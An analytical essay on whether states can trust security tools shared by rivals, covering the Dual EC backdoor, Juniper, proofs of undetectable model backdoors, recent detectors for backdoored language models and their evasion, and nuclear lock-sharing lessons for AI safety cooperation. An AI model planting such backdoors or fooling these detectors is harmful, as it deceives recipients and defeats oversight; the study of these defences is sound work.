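Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, generates the random numbers that encryption software needs for its secret keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, made it a standard in June 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, designed it.

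The generator keeps a secret number, its *state*. Each time it runs, it calculates an output for the software to use and a new state for the next run. Some outputs become public because encrypted connections send certain random numbers unencrypted. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including secret keys.

Dual EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve (a set of points with its own rules for addition). If the state is *s*, then, leaving out some details,

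output = *s* × Q

next state = *s* × P

Someone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q can multiply a public output, *s* × Q, by *d*. The result, *d* × *s* × Q, equals *s* × P, the next state.

The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. If Q is 5, P is 15 and the state is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who knows that P is 3 times Q can multiply the output by 3 to get the next state. Anyone could find the 3 by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody has published a practical way to do the equivalent on the curve. Whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and used it to derive one point from the other, and a reader of the standard cannot tell whether they did.

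Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. They suggested using a new random Q each time someone set up the generator.

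NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, saying it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. This was a weak defence, because knowing a secret number leaves no evidence in a published document. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces a 2004 email exchange in which a NIST employee asked where the point Q came from. A colleague replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. The standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and products that used their own points could not get federal certification.

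### What followed the 2013 disclosures

Citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. NIST immediately advised against using it. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software. NIST (2014) then removed Dual EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, and published the final revision without it in 2015.

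The secret number for the NSA's points has never become public, so researchers tested the danger by putting their own points into real encryption software. Bernstein and colleagues report that a cluster of 16 processors took less than three seconds to break a connection made by one version of BSAFE and about an hour for another version. Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and did not mind if others chose different points. The certification rule makes this explanation hard to accept. A letter in Notices of the AMS (2015) objected that Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, had defended the agency without directly denying the backdoor.

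Public inspection had therefore revealed the danger six years before the leaks, but anyone who acted on it then had to do so without proof. A state that received a design with an unexplained constant could have protected itself in 2007 by choosing its own constant or another generator.

The affair also damaged trust in older standards. According to the blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest recommended changing a digital-signature standard because it used curves that the NSA had chosen without explanation.

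### Distrust without a backdoor

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two encryption methods for devices with little computing power. The next year, the American delegation proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reports that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the NSA was promoting the methods because it knew how to break them. "I don't trust the designers," said the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman. The British delegate Chris Mitchell supported the methods because nobody had broken them, though he agreed that trust in American government participants had disappeared.

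The critics had technical objections too. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and more rounds make the cipher slower but harder to break. The NSA did not explain how it had chosen the number of rounds until 2017, and its explanation relied heavily on outsiders' research. Some delegates used the agency's own figures to calculate smaller safety margins than it had claimed. At a meeting that October, the NSA's representatives would not say whether the agency knew of any unpublished attacks.

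In April 2018 the ISO working group voted eight countries to four, with four abstentions, to cancel the project. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* states that the agency knows of no way to exploit either cipher and that more than 70 outside analyses support their security. It also quotes ISO as saying that the decision was "not a statement about the security or quality of the algorithms". According to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published separate standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio identification tags.

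Seventy analyses are good evidence against a weakness that academic cryptographers know how to find. They provide less evidence against one that only the NSA could find, which is what the delegates feared. The delegates also lost little by refusing the ciphers, because similar ones already existed. A Chinese laboratory would lose much more by refusing the only good tool for containing its AI agents.

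### Source code and compiled programs

Someone can read every line of a program's source code and still misunderstand what it does. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the Dual EC random number generator in its firewalls, with its own value for Q. In 2013 the company said this was safe because a second generator processed the output before anyone outside could see it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt customers' connections. Outside researchers found that the attacker had changed only a few constants, replacing Juniper's Q with another.

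*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* explains why the second generator had not helped. The program was supposed to run this generator in a loop until a counter reached 32. But another part of the program had already set the same counter to 32, so the loop never started and raw Dual EC output left the device. Anyone who knew the secret number for Juniper's Q could have exploited this from 2008. On a quick reading of the code, the protection appears to work, and even a careful reader cannot tell whether the mistake was deliberate.

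Juniper's customers had only the compiled program, which contains instructions for the processor but not the names and comments the programmers wrote in the source code. The researchers had to reconstruct readable code from dozens of versions of the firmware. A state that receives a compiled safety tool would need to do similar work before it could start the kind of review that source code allows. The case also shows that a weakness can be a threat whatever the supplier intends, because someone else can break in and take it over.

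Official certification is not a reliable substitute for checking the tool directly. Bernstein and colleagues found that a certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, failed its own self-test whenever a user selected Dual EC.

### Why testing a trained model is not enough

The recipient of a trained model may test it on many inputs. Suppose the model misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit pattern. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. A million random tests would have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of finding the right one. At a billion tests a second, trying half the patterns would take almost 300 years.

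Random testing works much better for accidental faults than for deliberate ones. If a fault affects a share *q* of ordinary inputs, the chance that *n* random tests will catch it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one input in a thousand, 3,000 tests give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A saboteur can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain, which makes *q* practically zero.

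In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection. They study classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The backdoor lets a dishonest supplier with a secret key change the model's decision by altering the input slightly. How much the researchers can prove depends on what the inspector can see.

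| | Inspector can only query the model | Inspector has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types that use random features, including a network with one hidden layer |
| Result | No efficient inspector can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ | No efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
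| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are hard to solve |

An *efficient* inspector is one whose work stays manageable as the model gets larger. The proofs show that an efficient inspector who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe no one can feasibly solve. If somebody found a fast solution to that problem, the proofs would no longer guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable.

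The theorem for inspectors who have the weights covers only two types of model, both far simpler than large language models. It shows that a sufficiently skilled supplier could make some backdoors undetectable, not that real backdoors usually are. The result for inspectors who can only query a model is much more general, so a recipient has good reason to insist on getting the weights.

A recipient may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the small alterations a supplier uses to trigger the backdoor. But the recipient has to know roughly how large those alterations are, and a supplier who expects the noise can plan for it. Further training may not help, since some of the backdoors they describe survive it.

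### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently had some success detecting backdoors in language models, mostly ones that researchers had planted. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false alarms in tests on one backdoored model. The method compares a model's answers with a safe baseline and inserts questions whose answers the tester already knows.

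The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which has had a broader test, relies on models often memorising some of the examples a saboteur used to train them. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them by whether the model reacts to them as it would to a trigger. It needs the model's files, so it cannot check a closed model from outside. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

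Suppose officials think a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent, which would be enough to change many decisions. But Microsoft has published its method, so a hostile supplier could scan its own model first and release it only if it passed, in which case a clean scan should barely change the officials' estimate.

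An alarm would not be conclusive either. With only 13 clean models in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20 per cent. At that rate, and with the same 10 per cent starting suspicion, about two in three alarms would be false, so a government that publicly accused a rival after one scan could easily be wrong.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, a method that does not depend on memorised text. The trusted model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and related prompts also stood out.

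They scored the method by how high it ranked the relevant prompts, where 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random ordering. They also tried training a model to evade the detector, but this did not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is encouraging, although a government could try evasion methods that they did not. The detector also needs a reference model that the recipient trusts and test prompts that are fairly close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised text in their own backdoored model, so Microsoft's scanner might struggle with that model.

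*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a saboteur can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, an inspector with the weights and enough labelled examples of the trigger can learn the rule that activates the backdoor. Training installs the backdoor by learning that rule from examples, so the inspector can learn it by running the same procedure. Experiments on four language models supported this result. However, an inspector rarely starts with examples of the trigger, and the proof does not cover a supplier who alters the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training.

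A recipient who finds the trigger may still not know how to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. Because they knew the triggers, they could find internal features that responded to these triggers with almost perfect accuracy, but those features did not always control the switch. Disabling a feature that responds to the trigger could therefore leave the behaviour intact.

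### Chips

A chip's circuits are too small to see without special equipment. Electrical tests, like tests of a trained model, can miss a vulnerability that only a rare input triggers. Inspectors can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph them, but this destroys the chip, so they can never fully examine the one they will use.

Photographs of a chip can also miss malicious changes. In 2013 the engineer Georg Becker and colleagues described changes that leave a chip's wiring looking normal under an optical microscope. Another team showed the following year that an electron microscope could reveal them. A state with a good laboratory may therefore find changes that a less equipped state would miss. In the H20 dispute, Chinese officials could have taken chips apart, but that alone could not have proved Nvidia's innocence.

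### What the remedies can do

Recipients can reduce their dependence on the sharer in several ways, each of which leaves something to trust.

| Remedy | Fear it addresses | What the recipient must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from a published idea | A backdoor or kill switch in the sharer's version, and spying through it | The idea itself and the recipient's own engineers |
| Open code with rewards for finding flaws | A backdoor or kill switch in the code | The skill of the reviewers, and their willingness to report what they find |
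| Reproducible builds | A hidden change between the source code and the finished program | The source code, the compiler and the computer |
| Joint development | A backdoor that one side adds alone | The recipient's ability to understand its partner's work |
| Random choice of devices for inspection | Devices altered for a particular user | The inspectors' ability to recognise a fault |
| Machine-checked proofs | Any fault that the proven property rules out | The definition of the property, the proof checker and the hardware |

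**Rebuilding** the tool is usually the best choice when the recipient has the staff to do it. The United States chose its main encryption standard, AES, in an open competition that two Belgian cryptographers won. American agencies use AES for classified information, and they can write their own software for it, so they do not need to trust any Belgian code.

Instead of using a shared trained model, such as one that monitors AI agents, a recipient can train its own version. If the recipient also uses its own code and random numbers, a hostile sharer can influence the result mainly through the training data. This is closer to the situation in which Kaneko finds that backdoors are recoverable. The recipient should still check or replace the data, and training a large model may be too expensive.

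Open code lets people with no connection to either government look for flaws. If each reviewer independently had a 30 per cent chance of finding a backdoor, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five reviewers found it. The chance would be lower if they used the same tools and missed the same things. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool, after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. A contributor had planted it after spending more than two years gaining the maintainers' trust. Access to the code helped Freund trace the problem, but nobody had caught it through routine code review. Rewards can attract more reviewers, although an intelligence agency may pay more for a flaw than the project does.

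**Reproducible builds** let everyone who compiles the same source code produce the same file. A recipient can then compare its own file with the sharer's, and any difference is a warning. If Juniper had published its code and used such builds, customers could have noticed that the Q in their software did not match the published one, unless the attacker had changed the published code too. A compiler can also add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984. Compiling with a second, unrelated compiler can help expose such a backdoor.

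Joint development lets both sides question each design choice as they make it. They can also choose constants together. Each side picks a random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, then both reveal and combine their numbers. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly. If the designers of Dual EC had derived Q from such a number by a suitable public method, nobody would have known the secret relation. But working together also makes spying easier, and a partner may still plant a backdoor, as Bucknall and colleagues warn.

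Random inspection stops a supplier from preparing a few clean devices for the inspectors. Suppose a state receives 1,000 devices and picks 50 at random to take apart. If the supplier has altered 100 of them, the chance of picking at least one altered device is more than 99 per cent. If the supplier has altered only one, the chance is 5 per cent. Random inspection therefore protects a large programme much better than it protects the one device that guards the programme's most important system. If every device has the same hidden fault, random choice adds nothing, because the inspectors will either recognise the fault in the first device or miss it in all 50.

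**Machine-checked proofs** can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. One new proof shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. As with Anthropic's lattice papers, a Chinese engineer could check the proofs without trusting Anthropic or Theorem.

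The engineer would still have to check exactly what the proof establishes. A program can be free of memory errors and still send its user's secrets abroad. Software proved to follow the Dual EC standard perfectly would still have had the backdoor, because the backdoor was in the standard. A recipient of a tool that monitors a national programme's AI agents might instead ask for proof that the software never opens a network connection. That proof would address one route for spying, but it would not show that the trained model inside the tool raises an alarm when it should.

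## Whether transfer depends on prior contact between specialists

Recipients of a foreign tool will have questions for its builders, and will trust the answers more readily if the two sides have worked together before. Simple tools raise fewer questions. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this difference between simple and complex tools helps explain why the United States shared nuclear safety devices with some countries and withheld them from others, even though an accidental explosion anywhere would threaten everyone. Ding studied four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

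### Simple and complex locks

An early permissive action link (PAL) was little more than a switch that blocked a weapon's firing circuit until someone entered the right code. A scientist could explain the idea in a few sentences without describing any particular warhead, and engineers in the listener's country could build their own version.

Later locks were harder to defeat, but also harder to explain to another country without revealing how warheads worked. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who took ten seconds per try could test them all in about 28 hours. Engineers therefore designed locks that disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. They also put the lock deep inside the warhead, where a thief could not easily wire around it. This required knowing every path by which a signal could reach the detonators. An American who helped fit such a lock to a foreign warhead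 would learn how that warhead worked, and the foreign engineers could infer something about American warheads from the advice.

Complex locks also require tacit knowledge, such as which parts tend to fail and which tests catch the failures. Ding argues that scientists need considerable trust to pass this on without exposing secrets. His theory predicts that a state can share a simple device without prior contact between specialists, but will share a complex one only if its specialists already cooperate with the recipient's.

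| Recipient | Technology | Earlier technical cooperation | Relations with the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early PALs | Little | Hostile | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Visits, but little joint work | Mixed | Withheld |
| Pakistan, around 2001 | Complex devices | Little | Partners after September 2001 | Withheld, with simpler help instead |
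| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex techniques | Substantial | Friendly at first, then worsening | Shared |

### The Soviet Union and Russia

The United States told the Soviet Union about its early locks in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech. Americans also explained them in a private meeting and at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs. Soviet officials could learn about the locks without showing anyone a warhead or installing American equipment.

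RAND instead credits the episode's success to earlier contact between the two countries, whose scientists had been meeting at Pugwash since 1957. But a public speech also reaches people who have never met the speaker. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the sharing partly to the simplicity of the early locks. It is unclear how much the American explanation influenced the Soviet Union's own locks. Ding's cases cover what the United States shared, which is easier to document than what the recipients used.

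American and Russian weapons scientists had already worked together when their governments agreed in 1994 to exchange information on warhead safety and security. They had measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and their laboratories had dealt with each other directly since 1992. Under the agreement, the United States shared complex techniques with Russia until 2007. The scientists settled the security rules in advance and concentrated on procedures and general techniques rather than specific weapon designs.

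### China

China asked for help with nuclear weapon locks (PALs) before the 1990s. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew brought the request home. American officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in many of the later events he describes.

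American scientists made nine visits to China between 1990 and 1999, but the United States still withheld complex safety devices. Ding finds that each side feared exposing its own weapons. Both had reason to be cautious. Hecker says three of the five Americans who toured the test site in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis. In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He learned only later that his hosts had conducted a nuclear test that week.

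American scientists also saw good reasons to help. Hecker and colleagues concluded in a 1994 white paper (Hecker 2026) that China kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling. Its warheads apparently lacked *one-point safety*, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Chinese scientists were particularly interested in working on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended it as one of four areas for cooperation.

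The State Department limited the initial programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes. The programme's most important event was in June 1998, when a civilian institute in Beijing hosted a demonstration of ways to guard and track nuclear materials. By then, Los Alamos had lost its close ties with the weapons scientists.

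In 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. Brandt and Hecker (2023) write in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that the committee also accused China of using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but thought it had probably used this to inform its own designs instead of copying American ones. The panel also thought scientific contact could benefit safety. Hecker says nobody has proved the allegations of espionage at Los Alamos, though as its former director he has a personal interest in the question.

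China responded by ending contact between its weapons scientists and the American laboratories. In 2003 an American official, Linton Brooks, proposed resuming it. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks got the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

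Hecker's account only partly supports Ding's theory. Specialists on both sides had known each other for years and wanted to work on weapons safety, but officials in Washington would not let them. Ding could reasonably reply that visits are no substitute for joint work. But officials who feared espionage had to approve the joint work before it could build any trust, so trust between scientists could not replace trust between their governments.

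### Pakistan

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, initially after its first nuclear tests in 1998, according to a New York Times report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons. Many government nuclear experts wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks, a concern that had also kept the Clinton administration from sharing them with China.

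After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan about $100 million worth of simpler help. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* describes it as training and equipment and puts it at about 1 per cent of all American aid to Pakistan in the period. The equipment ranged from helicopters to night-vision goggles but did not include PALs, which, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the American government ruled out for legal reasons.

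Pakistani officials suspected that any American technology in their warheads could contain a kill switch. American officials asked for design details, which they would have needed to fit a complex lock. A Pakistani general could reasonably see both the questions and the lock as ways to disable the arsenal. Secrecy may have limited even the simpler help. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) mentions a debate over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details had made the American programme less effective.

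The United States shared simple equipment with Pakistan but withheld complex locks in the same years, so the general state of relations cannot explain the difference. Ding's theory can explain it, but so can the law, because the legal restrictions applied to the locks and not to night-vision goggles.

### Other explanations

Legal restrictions explain the refusal to help Pakistan better than the refusal to help China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and it defines nuclear-weapon states as those that tested a weapon before 1967. Pakistan does not qualify, but China does, so the treaty was a weak reason to refuse China's request in 1982. In 1994 the United States signed an agreement that allowed it to cooperate legally with Russia.

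The general state of relations between countries does not explain these cases well. The United States shared early locks with its main enemy and withheld later ones from Pakistan, a partner against terrorism. Pakistan's distrust explains some of its reluctance, but China asked for the locks in 1982 and for help with weapons safety in the 1990s.

Domestic politics kept the Chinese programme from recovering. The Cox report came too late to explain why the United States withheld help earlier in the 1990s, although fear of Chinese espionage was already strong in Washington.

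Urgency is the most serious alternative to Ding's theory in the Russian case. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former nuclear complex had large stocks of poorly guarded material and many weapons scientists without enough work. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China but did not find it. Russian scientists also had less to learn from Americans than Chinese scientists did. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, China 45, and the United States 1,054. In terms of the sharer's inequality, sharing with Russia would have brought a larger reduction in danger (*Δp* × *L*) and a smaller loss from making the recipient more capable (*k*) than sharing with China. The United States might have shared complex techniques with Russia for these reasons even if the two countries' scientists had been strangers.

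### How much four cases can prove

If each case had an even chance of fitting the theory by luck, all four would fit about 6 per cent of the time. But this figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a researcher who already knows the outcomes can look for a theory that fits them. There is also only one example of each kind of success. Only the Soviet case shows a state sharing a nuclear lock with little earlier cooperation, and only the Russian case shows a state sharing complex techniques after a lot of cooperation.

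The United States did the sharing in every case, so the pattern may reflect American secrecy laws or the power of Congress. Cooperation between Russia and China would make a good comparison. Hecker dates it to 1992, and he and his colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the United States may have achieved little by withholding the locks besides leaving Russia to supply them. But the evidence is thin, and Hecker found that most of the cooperation concerned the science of nuclear weapons and much less of it concerned safety and security.

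Contact may also result from trust rather than cause it, since governments tend to let their weapons scientists meet when relations are already improving. To separate the two, a researcher would need cases where contact began for an unrelated reason. Hecker's account includes one. The American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia belonged to the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964, long before their governments had normal relations. Nix later worked at Los Alamos, and Yang arranged Agnew's 1982 tour and many later visits. Through this chance acquaintance, Americans gained access to China's test site, but the United States still did not share its locks.

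### What later contact achieved

Civilian specialists kept working together after the Cox report. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities with radioactive materials. Hecker believes that China's weapons sites also benefited through the civilian institute, although he says elsewhere that he is not sure how much of the work the defence side adopted. Safety knowledge can therefore reach a secret programme through people outside it, but those who shared the knowledge may never find out how it was used.

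From 2014 to 2020, Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese nuclear experts that drew on relationships from the 1990s. Brandt and Hecker explain that participants avoided most concerns about technology transfer by focusing on threats and on what a security system would need to do. They often worked through imaginary attacks together. China could build the equipment itself, so it did not need American hardware.

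The relationships also helped persuade Chinese specialists that nuclear terrorism was a problem in China. When Hecker first raised it with them in 2004, they said it was not, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. This benefit differs from the one in Ding's theory because it affects whether a recipient believes a warning, which can matter even when the precaution itself is simple.

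American and Chinese experts still hold an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helps organise it, says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on the subject. The experts met on 28 and 29 July 2026 near Beijing, at a training centre their governments had built together and opened ten years earlier. According to Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, they agreed that humans must stay involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency should have the money and authority to govern such uses.

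Neither account mentions the transfer of any safety tool, so the dialogue is evidence that contact can outlast a political breakdown, but not that contact leads to sharing. If official cooperation resumes, Ding's theory predicts that it will go further in nuclear security than in fields where experts have stopped meeting.

### Which AI techniques resemble an early lock

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) suggests that Ding's work can help judge proposals for AI safety cooperation. Two questions follow from Ding's theory. Could a stranger rebuild a safety technique from a description? Would helping someone use it expose a secret system? The answers below are rough judgements.

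| AI safety technique | Can a stranger rebuild it? | Does helping expose secrets? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on outgoing network traffic | Yes | Hardly any | Early lock |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, with some trial and error | Hardly any | Early lock |
| Test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons | Only partly | Yes, both weapons knowledge and the model's abilities | Complex lock |
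| Monitor that reads a closed model's internal activity | Only partly | Yes, including the model's weights | Complex lock |
| The same kind of monitor for an open-weight model | Only partly | Much less | Neither |

A monitor for an open-weight model can be complex without exposing much secret information, so it does not fit Ding's categories. An American researcher could download a DeepSeek model, build a monitor for it and publish the result without seeing anything DeepSeek keeps secret.

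People who call for a permissive action link for AI would need to specify which generation of lock they mean. A rule that two people must enter codes before an agent can run is easy to explain. A lock that still works after someone steals the model's weights and retrains it would be much more complex, and its designers would need to know a lot about the model.

Close cooperation on complex techniques also risks teaching a rival how to run research, even if secrets are redacted. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors to American nuclear laboratories were more interested in how Americans organised research than in particular weapons information. Similarly, a Chinese engineer who spent months with an American AI safety team could learn how a leading laboratory plans experiments and finds mistakes, which would also help with building more capable models.

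### Where the comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and changes quickly, and that private companies develop much of it. Experts also disagree more about its dangers. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI can itself be useful.

AI developers publish far more than weapons laboratories do, so a competing project can learn a fairly complex method by reading and experimenting, as DeepSeek did with Anthropic's constitutional method. AI agents that write and test code may also supply some of the know-how that a paper leaves out. Both make contact between specialists less important than it was for nuclear weapons.

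Software is also easy to copy. Soviet engineers using American advice on locks had to design and build a device for each type of weapon. A laboratory can install a software tool on thousands of computers within hours and pass it on to others just as quickly. The sharer therefore has more reason to worry about who ends up with it. But the recipient can test a copy on an isolated computer without risking its main systems, an option Pakistan did not have with a lock inside a warhead.

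The speed of AI development makes contact between specialists harder to build in time. A warhead can stay in service for decades, so it may be worth spending years preparing a single safety improvement. About four years passed between Hecker's white paper and the 1998 demonstration in Beijing, which is about 16 times the 93 days by which the leading Chinese open model recently trailed public American ones. If specialists started to build trust only after discovering a dangerous fault, they probably couldn't share a complex remedy before the affected models became obsolete, so they would need to be in contact already.

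### How to test the theory on AI

Researchers could collect several dozen AI safety techniques and record whether rival developers adopted them. One group would rate how complex each technique was, without knowing whether rivals had adopted it. Another would record whether specialists from the two developers had already worked together. The researchers should define contact in advance, for example as at least one joint project in the previous three years. Otherwise, a supporter of the theory could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the relationship had been too weak.

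Suppose developers adopted 60 per cent of simple techniques without earlier contact and 65 per cent with it, but 10 per cent of complex techniques without contact and 40 per cent with it. The gap would be 5 points for simple techniques and 30 for complex ones, as Ding's theory predicts. If the gap were 30 points for both, tacit knowledge would be a poor explanation. Trust could also explain a gap, because developers that trust each other may meet more often and adopt more of each other's work.

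An experiment could separate the effect of contact from that of earlier trust. If 100 engineers from competing laboratories applied for 50 places at a workshop on monitoring AI agents, the organisers could choose by lottery and give all 100 the same written instructions. They could then compare how many people in each group got the method working, and how long it took them. Because chance would decide who attended, earlier trust could not explain a difference between the groups. The organisers would need to test both a simple method and a complex one, since Ding's theory predicts that attending will help much more with the complex one.

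The new dialogue between the American and Chinese governments may also provide evidence about Ding's theory. American officials say it will include methods for testing AI models. The two countries' testers have little history of working together, so if they soon exchange a complex test and both use it, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If they exchange only general descriptions, that would support the theory somewhat, though fear of helping a rival could produce the same result.
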